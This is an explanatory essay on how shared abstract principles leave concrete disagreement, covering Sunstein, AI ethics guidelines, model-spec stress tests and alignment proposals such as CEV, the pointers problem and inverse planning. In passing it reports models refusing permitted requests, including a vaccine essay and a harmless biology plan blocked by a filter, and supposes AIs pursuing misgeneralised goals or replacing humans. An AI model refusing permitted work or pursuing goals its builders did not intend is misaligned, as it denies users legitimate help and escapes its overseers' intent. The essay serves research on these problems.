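Institutions often adopt a principle without settling what it requires. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this one kind of *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on something without sharing a complete theory that connects general principles to concrete conclusions. For example, American legislators were able to create large regulatory agencies because they agreed that regulation should be "reasonable" or leave "a margin of safety". They left others to decide what these terms required in practice, such as how much pollution is reasonable.

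Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. No principle appeared in all of them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

The documents differ much more about what these principles require. Some call for organisations to be transparent about their source code, and others about their use of data or their investments in AI. Developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry are responsible for what AI does, depending on the document. AI should benefit customers according to some documents and "all sentient creatures" according to one. These are differences in extension, because the documents apply the same word to different disclosures, people or beings.

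Jobin and colleagues also found that some principles conflict, and that the guidelines didn't make clear which should take priority. For example, collecting larger and more varied datasets can make a system less biased, but this is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data. Two organisations could mean the same thing by "fairness" and "privacy" and still disagree about whether to collect the data.

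Some of the apparent convergence comes from how the researchers grouped the documents' terms. The category "justice and fairness" includes equality, diversity, access to technology and the right to challenge a decision. A document that asked only for unbiased data and one that asked only for a right of appeal would both count towards the 68. The selection of documents matters too, since the United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84, and no African or South American country was represented on its own.

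*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) nevertheless calls the convergence promising and says it is good if different parties accept the same principles for different reasons.

Sunstein is more interested in the reverse case, where people agree on a verdict but not on the reasons for it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. For example, some people want to protect endangered species for nature's own sake, some because ecosystems depend on them, and some because an obscure species might provide a medicine, but they can all support the same law. This kind of agreement is especially useful to judges, who have to decide many cases quickly, alongside colleagues whose basic principles they reject.

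Sunstein quotes the judge Stephen Breyer, who gave a similar explanation of how a commission had written sentencing guidelines for American courts. The commission relied on past practice because there were good arguments for incompatible principles. Breyer suggested asking friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, and predicted that their lists wouldn't match.

Ruthenis and Sunstein mean different things by a higher level of abstraction, which may explain why this seems to contradict Ruthenis's expectation that people agree more at higher levels. Ruthenis moves up by leaving out detail, so there is less to disagree about. Sunstein's high-level theories, such as utilitarianism, are general reasons that apply to every case, so people who disagree about the theory may have a lot to argue about. "Protect endangered species" leaves out detail, but Sunstein would still count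 it as low-level because it doesn't depend on any one theory.

Agreement on a verdict can also end when the case changes. If a species has no medical use and its ecosystem doesn't depend on it, only people who value nature for its own sake still have their original reason to protect it. Sunstein gives examples of such agreements but doesn't measure how often people reach them or how long they last.

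### Language models with the same rules

Companies that develop language models write documents known as model specifications or constitutions, which set out how their models should behave, and use them in training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents leave unresolved. They proceeded in four steps:

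1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. They had three language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. Some requests also made clear which choice the user wanted. In one, a user asks for a paragraph to persuade a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.
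3. They collected answers from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
4. They had a language model score how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour).

To measure disagreement, they calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each of the two values and took the larger. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can be at most half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so in every such case at least two models were 3 or more points apart. For example, if six models score 3 and six score 6, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5.

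At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and there was substantial disagreement across most of the models in more than 70,000. But Zhang and colleagues had designed the scenarios to be difficult, and the four companies train their models on different rules.

The five OpenAI models are a better test, because OpenAI had published a detailed specification for its models. Zhang and colleagues used three language models as graders, including o3, which was also one of the five models tested. They counted an answer as a failure if most graders judged that it broke the rules or that its compliance was unclear.

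| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models pass | Some pass and some fail | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

All five models failed in more scenarios when their answers were very different. This is more informative than the increase in scenarios with at least one failure, which isn't surprising. If the rules are clear, at least one of five very different answers should usually be acceptable. When none is, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rules conflict or are ambiguous, and they found examples of both. All five could also fail because the models all handle that scenario badly.

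### Why readers of the same rules disagree

The graders had the whole specification in front of them, but they often reached different verdicts. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Two graders agreed about 72% of the time on average. If each had flagged 40% of the answers at random, two graders would have agreed 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses how far the graders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

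(72 − 52) / (100 − 52) ≈ 0.42.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement. Differences in strictness don't fully explain the graders' disagreement. If Claude had flagged every answer that o3 flagged, plus some others, the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of the answers, but they disagreed on 32.5%.

Individual cases suggest several explanations.

| What the user asked for | What the models or graders disagreed about | Likely explanation |
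|---|---|---|
| A home-school science course without evolution or climate change | Whether leaving out established theories breaks the rule to be factual | Different extensions of "factual" |
| A full account of how a bank assesses the risk of a loan | Whether a made-up teaching example counts as financial advice and needs a disclaimer | Different extensions of "advice" |
| A great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, rewritten in slang and emojis | Whether the user's right to adapt family material outweighs respect for its seriousness | Conflict between principles |
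| Information that could help research or cause harm | Whether to assume the user means well or to put safety first | Conflict between principles, and uncertainty about who is asking |
| Instructions for making weapons for self-defence | Whether to add safer alternatives to a refusal, though graders accepted every answer | Different rankings within a shared extension |

Other disagreements involved facts. One user asked for code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust. The models disagreed about how to respond, although these types are a normal part of the language and don't threaten anyone's security.

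Some differences in behaviour have causes other than different readings of the rules. A separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Claude 4 Opus, for example, blocked a harmless request for a plan to study synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues also found that each company's models tended to favour certain values when the rules left room for choice. Claude models put ethical responsibility first, while Google's Gemini emphasised emotional depth and OpenAI's models emphasised efficiency. These preferences are closer to different rankings of values than to different views of which cases a term covers.

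*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tests single principles instead of a long document. Different language models read the same principle and judged whether it applied to a pair of responses and, if so, which response it favoured. They agreed 82.8% of the time on whether it applied and 72.2% of the time on which response it favoured. Choosing the favoured response leaves more room for judgement because it depends on how well each response satisfies the principle, as well as on whether the principle applies.

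When the same model judged the same principles again, it gave the same answers 87.0% and 80.5% of the time. Two runs of one model therefore disagreed about the favoured response in 19.5% of cases, compared with 27.8% for two different models. The paper attributes a substantial portion of the disagreement between models to real differences in interpretation, but by these figures more than two thirds of it could come from models being inconsistent with themselves. The remaining 8 percentage points still suggest that different models interpret the same written principles somewhat differently in practice.

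The problem can be worse when a principle is very general. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), researchers who trained a model to do what is good for humanity worried that this leaves the interpretation to the model, and that the interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. More rules of interpretation can't completely remove this difficulty because, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out, they contain general terms that need interpreting too. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* therefore proposes adding human decisions about particular cases from many cultures to illustrate what the principles mean.

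### How much shared principles narrow disagreement

Testing whether a principle makes people's decisions more alike requires comparing people who accept it with people who don't. Prothro and Grigg couldn't do this, because almost everyone in their survey accepted the general principles. Surveys on equality are more useful, because people differ in how much they value it. Hanel and colleagues report that in most European countries, people who value equality more also tend to support gender equality more. In Turkey, people value equality in general as much as other Europeans do, but those who value it more are slightly less likely to support gender equality. Turks may be less likely to see relations between men and women as a matter of equality, or may put another value first. So knowing that someone values equality helps predict their view of a particular issue in some countries but can mislead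 in others.

People might also agree more when they work out what a principle implies. In Prothro and Grigg's survey, highly educated voters gave the most democratic answers to all ten applications, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for income and town. Prothro and Grigg attributed this to a better grasp of what the general principles imply. The survey gives some support for this explanation, since educated voters were much more likely than others to oppose limiting a referendum to well-informed people, although that limit would hardly have affected them. Education could also have changed which groups people trusted or which values they put first. Its effect was limited in any case, since agreement among the highly educated reached 90% on only three of the ten applications in Ann Arbor and on none in Tallahassee.

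For language models, the best evidence of narrowing is that all five OpenAI models passed in about three quarters of the random scenarios, even though each scenario set two values against each other. The specification probably explains some of this agreement, but models from one company also have much else in common. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although graders judged that refusing broke the specification's rule about presenting any point of view. Zhang and colleagues think the models refused because they prioritized factual accuracy. If so, all five put one of the specification's principles ahead of another.

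The 72.2% agreement between models in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* is likewise well above the 50% that coin tosses would produce. But the models might have preferred many of the same responses without reading any principle. Researchers could measure the principle's effect by asking the models to compare the same responses with and without it and seeing how much their agreement rises.

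## What this means for aligning AI with abstract values

Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what people want. Many proposals start from abstract values, such as human flourishing or a list of principles, because nobody can write down a utility for every concrete state. The system still needs a map from those values to concrete states, and the proposals differ in who or what supplies it.

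### Combining everyone's values

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. The map comes mostly from these better-informed people. If A and B from the small world would both come to see state 3 as good, the AI can go there, even if neither likes it today.

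The designers still have to supply part of the map. "Knew more" doesn't specify which facts a person learns first, and Ruthenis thinks the order may change their conclusions. "The people they wish they were" is another abstract description, and someone who wishes to be kinder may have only a vague idea of which acts are kind. One commenter on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* doubted that even a single person's considered wishes form a coherent framework that would still work in very unfamiliar circumstances.

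Ruthenis would multiply people's most abstract utility functions if they turned out to differ. This works only if the functions map concrete states to abstract ones in the same way. Suppose there are eight concrete states. Person A counts states 1 to 4 as good, person B counts 5 to 8 as good, and both give good states a utility of 1 and bad states a utility of 0. At the abstract level, "good" is worth 1 to both people, so the product is 1 and the AI should make things good. But each concrete state has a utility of 0 for one of them, so the product is always 0 and the AI has no reason to prefer any state. If B counts 3 to 6 as good instead, the concrete product is 1 in states 3 and 4, but we could not have learned this from the abstract calculation.

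Multiplying utilities also requires choosing a zero point for each person. In the earlier example, one plan gave two people utilities of 20 and 1 and another gave them 10 each, and the second had the larger product. Adding 20 to all of the second person's utilities leaves that person's preferences unchanged, but the products become 20 × 21 = 420 and 10 × 30 = 300, so the first plan wins. Maximising the sum maximises the expected utility of a randomly chosen person, a property Ruthenis attributes to the product. With the original utilities, a random person expects 10.5 from the first plan and 10 from the second. Maximising the product maximises the average logarithm of utility, which is why it favours equal shares.

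### Training on written principles

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements become training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements instead. In both cases, the map comes from the judge. Three language models that graded answers against OpenAI's specification agreed only about 72% of the time, so the choice of judge matters. Using a single judge would make the training more consistent, but the trained model would also learn the mistakes in that judge's map.

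*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that such methods work where people and the system already represent the situation in the same way, and that training on values alone can't make up for a mismatch. In the cholesterol example, a trainer who thinks only about total cholesterol will equally reward a drug that lowers LDL and one that lowers HDL. More of this trainer's judgements would not help, because the trainer doesn't distinguish LDL from HDL.

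### Pointing an AI at one of its own concepts

Wentworth describes a third approach in *The Plan* (2023). Researchers would learn to read an AI's internal concepts, find one that makes a good target, and redirect the AI's own search for plans towards it. People would only have to recognise the right concept, because the AI's world model already connects it to concrete states.

Recognising a concept inside a neural network is difficult. Researchers often treat single neurons, or directions in the network's activity, as the units that represent concepts, but then find that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they chose the units themselves instead of discovering which ones the network uses. Researchers can also find a concept that isn't there, because a flexible enough alignment map can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

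The match doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the AI maximises a score *V* that is always within ε of what people want, *U*. If *l* is the state with the highest score and *m* is the state that people would like best, then

*U*(*l*) ≥ *V*(*l*) − ε ≥ *V*(*m*) − ε ≥ *U*(*m*) − 2ε.

So people lose at most 2ε if the match holds in every state. But suppose it holds in 999 states, where scores range from 0 to 10, and fails in one, which scores 100 but is worth −50. Someone choosing at random would pick that state one time in a thousand, while an AI that maximised the score would pick it every time. Wentworth gives the example of a Soviet factory that made useless tiny nails when planners counted nails and useless huge ones when they weighed them.

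He thinks people can sometimes find a definition that doesn't fail in this way. For example, an engineer might design a device so that its radio leaks have no *correlation* with its internal signals, but an adversary could still extract information with subtler statistics. No statistical method will work if the leaks have no *mutual information* with the signals. This is encouraging about definitions in general, but nobody has yet produced a comparable definition of human flourishing.

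### When an AI changes its ontology

Even an AI with the right map may later replace its model of the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world using only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer clear what its goal refers to.

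De Blanc's solution is to carry the utility function over with a *stochastic map* φ, which gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. He chooses φ as follows:

1. Take φ together with a second map that goes from old states to new ones.
2. Translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back.
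3. Compare this with what the new ontology predicts directly. Do the same in the other direction, and compare what each ontology predicts the agent will see.
4. Choose the two maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same.

The names of the states play no part in this. Only the structure matters, meaning what each action does and what the agent sees.

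His example is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, his program matched the new end cells to the old ones, the second cell to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It matched the middle cell to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end. If it had valued the four old cells at 0, 4, 8 and 10, it would value the five new ones at 0, 4, about 6, 8 and 10.

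This works because the two ends look different and the agent can tell left from right. Now take the commenter's ontology, which has the states "good" (worth 1) and "bad" (worth 0) and the actions "stay" and "swap". Suppose both states look the same to the agent. The agent's new ontology also has two states that look the same, *p* and *q*. "Stay" leaves the state unchanged and "swap" changes it to the other.

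| Map | Utility of *p* | Utility of *q* | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is good, *q* is bad | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| *p* is bad, *q* is good | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Each is good with a probability of 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 bits |

The first two maps both preserve the structure perfectly, but they lead the agent to pursue opposite states. The third best represents the agent's uncertainty but has the worst score. Because its probabilities are 50–50, translating a state back and forth erases which state it was, adding a penalty of 1 bit for each of the two states, under each of the two actions, in each direction. A program that starts from a random guess will therefore tend to settle on one of the first two maps and report a perfect match, with an even chance of having reversed the agent's goal.

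A single visible difference would solve the problem. If a lamp is on only in the good state, and the new ontology predicts that it is on only in *p*, the second map makes a prediction that is certain to be wrong, so its mismatch becomes infinite. De Blanc's method is therefore most useful for goals that involve something the agent can see. He also calls it ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

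### Values about things people can't see

Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most human values are about things people don't see directly. People want others, including those they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. In his terms, human values are a function of latent variables in human models of the world. The *pointers problem* is to find out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the real world or in another agent's model.

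He uses the problem to explain why some obvious ways to learn people's values would fail. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if news pictures show mass graves, but can't object to killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that the person wants killings kept out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may involve things they have no concept of, as genetic engineering would have for a premodern person. Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem either, because people's choices don't show how much they care about strangers those choices never affect.

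An AI that relies on the human model of the world will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. If it relies on its own model, the things people value may not be defined there, though Wentworth thinks many of them would be. Even an alien would notice trees, because examining one tree gives information about others. But someone may also care about the happiness of ghosts, which a better model will not contain.

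What the AI should do in that case depends partly on the person's values. One person who learned that there were no ghosts might still want the family graves looked after, and another might stop caring about them. No general rule for matching two models can determine which a particular person would want.

### If human concepts don't translate

Wentworth considers what would follow if natural abstraction failed badly and human concepts couldn't be faithfully translated into a powerful AI's ontology. Nobody could give the AI human values, and it wouldn't reliably follow instructions because it would attach its own meanings to the words. If it wanted to keep humans around, it might replace us with something that took fewer resources and met its own definition of "human". Attempts to read its concepts would find only rough correlations, which would stop holding in new situations. Wentworth considers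 a 99% probability of doom reasonable in that case, but he puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction at perhaps 10–20%.

A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's is less absolute. He expects an AI to share some concepts used only to predict nature, such as "electron", and to differ from us more on concepts about actions. The largest differences would be in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because a being that never makes an effort may have no use for it. He considers human values heavily reflective. The natural latents theorem gives little reason to expect that such concepts will translate, since it guarantees a translation only for information that several parts of the world share.

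Other commenters questioned how much this explains. One pointed out that two people's brains also differ, so one person could misunderstand another's "be helpful" in the same way, and asked how much difference is too much. Another thought one could in principle predict what an alien finds easy to understand without sharing any of its ways of reflecting. Yudkowsky guessed that most of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether current methods can reliably give an AI any goal its builders intend, even one that translates well. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either.

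### Knowing a concept and being guided by it

An AI that deals with people has to predict them, and knowing what they value helps. One commenter on Wentworth's post expected any efficient model of human behaviour to include human values as fairly explicit variables. It might even include the values people would reach after more thought, since these could help predict behaviour in the same way that knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. If so, a capable AI will learn our concepts whether or not it would have arrived at them on its own.

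The same commenter saw little reason to expect those variables to determine what the AI wants. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do. For alignment, the AI's goal has to refer to its model of human values, and training may not produce that connection.

Suppose an AI models the world in terms of quantum fields, and its builders train it to match a philosopher's verdicts. Both the philosopher's beliefs and the sound waves in one part of the room match every verdict, so the training data fit a goal based on either one. After the philosopher leaves, the sound waves there no longer match the philosopher's beliefs. The AI may still be able to predict perfectly what the philosopher would say, but its goal could be about the sound waves in that part of the room.

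A critic replied that developers already test their models on data held back from training, and that a person could always stay in the room. Held-back data help only if they include cases where the two candidates differ, and nobody can collect the philosopher's verdicts on situations the philosopher never sees. Keeping a person present provides those verdicts, but it is expensive and fails for decisions too complex for the person to judge. The quantum-field AI is a deliberately extreme example. If an AI models people in terms of beliefs and wishes, as people do, beliefs explain the verdicts much more simply than the air does, and training is more likely to favour them.

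### Mistaking ignorance for a preference

An observer trying to learn what someone values can go wrong by ignoring how that person sees the situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's rewards from their actions, usually by assuming that they know how the world works and act almost optimally. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the person has a simplified picture of the task, called a *construal*.

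In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is sometimes in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she prefers it.

Suppose an observer watches her three times. The first time, she can reach both the bakery and the restaurant by the street, and she goes to the bakery. The other two times, the bakery is in the courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that people choose the place they prefer 90% of the time when they think they can reach both, and otherwise go to the only one they think they can reach.

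| Explanation | First trip | Each later trip | All three trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows about the doors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers the restaurant, knows about the doors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers the restaurant, doesn't know | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the doors compares only the first and third rows and gives the bakery a probability of 0.009 / 0.09 = 10%. An observer who considers all four explanations, and starts out treating them as equally likely, gives the bakery a probability of 0.909 / 1.09, or about 83%.

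Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on three grids, where light-coloured squares called notches served as the unlocked buildings. When a person preferred the enclosed goal but didn't understand notches, a program that inferred only rewards was confident and wrong about that preference, while a program that inferred the reward and the construal together identified it correctly. When the person did understand notches, the two programs did equally well.

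They then showed the same routes to 100 people. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of them inferred the preference correctly, and in the difficult one 70% did. The instructions warned participants that travellers might not notice the notches, so the experiment shows that people can take a construal into account, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted. The participants' answers correlated more strongly with the joint program's (0.97) than with the reward-only program's (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

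Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the mistake can cost:

γ · *R* / (1 − γ)² × the largest mismatch between the real and imagined effects of an action.

Here *R* is the largest reward and γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. If γ is 0.9 and *R* is 1, the limit is 90 times the mismatch. But no two policies can differ by more than 20 in total reward in that case, so the limit is informative only for mismatches below about 0.22. Mistaking an open door for a wall is a mismatch of 2, so the formula is of little use in Alice's case, and the evidence comes from the simulations.

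Alice is wrong about a fact. She and the observer agree about what counts as a bakery, and she would change her route if she were told about the door. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the commenter's fourth premise. It shows that an observer can get someone's values wrong by assuming that person understands the world the same way, but it doesn't test people who would still disagree about what is good once they knew the facts.

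### Later tests

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tested whether an observer could make up for a missing construal by inventing a reward. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then gave a standard program the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. It still imitated the driver poorly. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the imitation crossed mainly the first and sometimes never reached the goal.

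A program that modelled attention could recover how strongly simulated drivers tended to overlook ice and traffic cones. It did worse with parked cars because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers attended to them whatever their bias. Their behaviour therefore gave little evidence of that bias. In ten scenes from real traffic, the method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the rewards were known and used no human drivers, so they did not test whether an observer can infer both values and construals from real behaviour.

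Language models offer another way to infer what people think and want. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), people inferred the goal of someone with a false belief 76.7% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 42.7% of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models. In the newer *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), three small models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, completed every transport task on 35 set-ups with a route supplied in advance. But they never gave a fully correct account of what the people involved believed afterwards, and they got only 53–62% of individual beliefs right. Claude averaged 69.0% after supplied routes and 93.9% after routes it had chosen itself, and Gemini made no mistakes. Some current models can therefore track people's beliefs in such tasks, but success at the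 task doesn't show that a model has done so.

Correctly inferring a person's utility function may still not be enough to align an AI with their values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated *because* she values not having the flu. A utility function can assign a high number to both, but it can't represent that she values the vaccination for the sake of avoiding the flu. If the vaccine stopped working, an AI that had only these numbers might keep vaccinating her.

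### Adding examples to the principles

One remedy is to give an AI verdicts on particular cases along with the principles. In the small world, once B has classified five of the eight states and used both labels, only 2³ = 8 of the 254 maps remain. Examples also expose disagreements early, because people who would all accept a principle may object to a verdict.

Teaching by example requires many verdicts. In the earlier world with 30 features, even a million examples would cover less than 0.1% of the states. The AI has to guess the verdicts for the rest, and its guesses depend on which states it treats as similar. Examples also can't teach a distinction that the people judging them can't see, as with the pictures that leave out the killings.

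### Asking when the answer matters

An AI can ask fewer questions if it needs only enough information to act. Suppose A is choosing a state for B, and knows that B's good states are 1 to 4, 3 to 6 or 5 to 8, depending on which of three maps is B's. No state is good on all three maps, but A can ask whether state 5 is good, then go there if B says yes and to state 1 if B says no. If B says yes, A still doesn't know which of two maps is B's, but state 5 is good on both.

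*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to wishes that people leave unstated. A tourist asks for a route to a museum and expects a view of the river on the way, but doesn't mention it because every route the tourist knows crosses the river. An AI that knows about the metro might plan a route without that view. In the paper's method, the AI considers many models of the world that the user might have and lists the places that would be unavoidable in each. It then looks for a plan that passes through all of these places, and asks the user questions only if there isn't one.

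In three of the four kinds of environment, this method took about 3.2 questions on average on eight-by-eight grids, compared with 11.6 for asking about every candidate. In the fourth, both methods took 3.2. The calculation took more than five minutes even on grids this small, and Tulli and colleagues ran only three trials per configuration and no study with real users. The method also assumes that one of the candidate models is right and that people recognise what they want when asked, but someone who has never thought about "happiness machines" may have no settled answer.

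### Choosing what is good under many maps

If an AI can't ask, it can prefer actions that are good on every map it considers plausible. It can then act without knowing whose map is right, but it gives up some expected value when it is nearly sure. Suppose a safe option is worth 6 on both of two maps, and a risky option is worth 10 on the first map and 0 on the second. If the first map is 90% likely to be right, the risky option is worth 9 on average, so choosing the safe one gives up 3.

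The number of states that every map counts as good also falls quickly as maps are added. If each map independently has a 50% chance of counting each of the eight states as good, one map has four good states on average, three maps share one, and five share only 0.25. The AI may then have no permitted action, even though doing nothing could also be bad on every map. Dropping unlikely maps makes action possible again, but one of the dropped maps may be the right one.

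### Leaving people separate domains

People could also agree to use different maps in different places, as in Ruthenis's idea of a safe garden for everyone. The AI would follow A's map in A's domain and B's map in B's domain, without ever needing a shared meaning of "good".

Under separation, each party controls less than the whole, and someone has to decide who gets a domain and how large it is. The person in the flatworm example might not offer the worm even its cubic mile. Separation also fails people who care about what happens in other domains, such as someone who believes animals are suffering there. Children may be born in a domain whose map they come to reject, so they would need a right to leave that somebody outside the domain would have to enforce.

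Even if people have separate domains, they need rules about how they affect each other. A rule like "Don't harm your neighbours" is abstract, so people can disagree about which actions break it. They would have to agree about far fewer cases than if they shared one domain, since most of what people do in their own gardens doesn't affect their neighbours. But if two neighbours disagree about whether the smell of one's frying fish harms the other, the AI can't follow both interpretations, and someone has to decide which one it should use.
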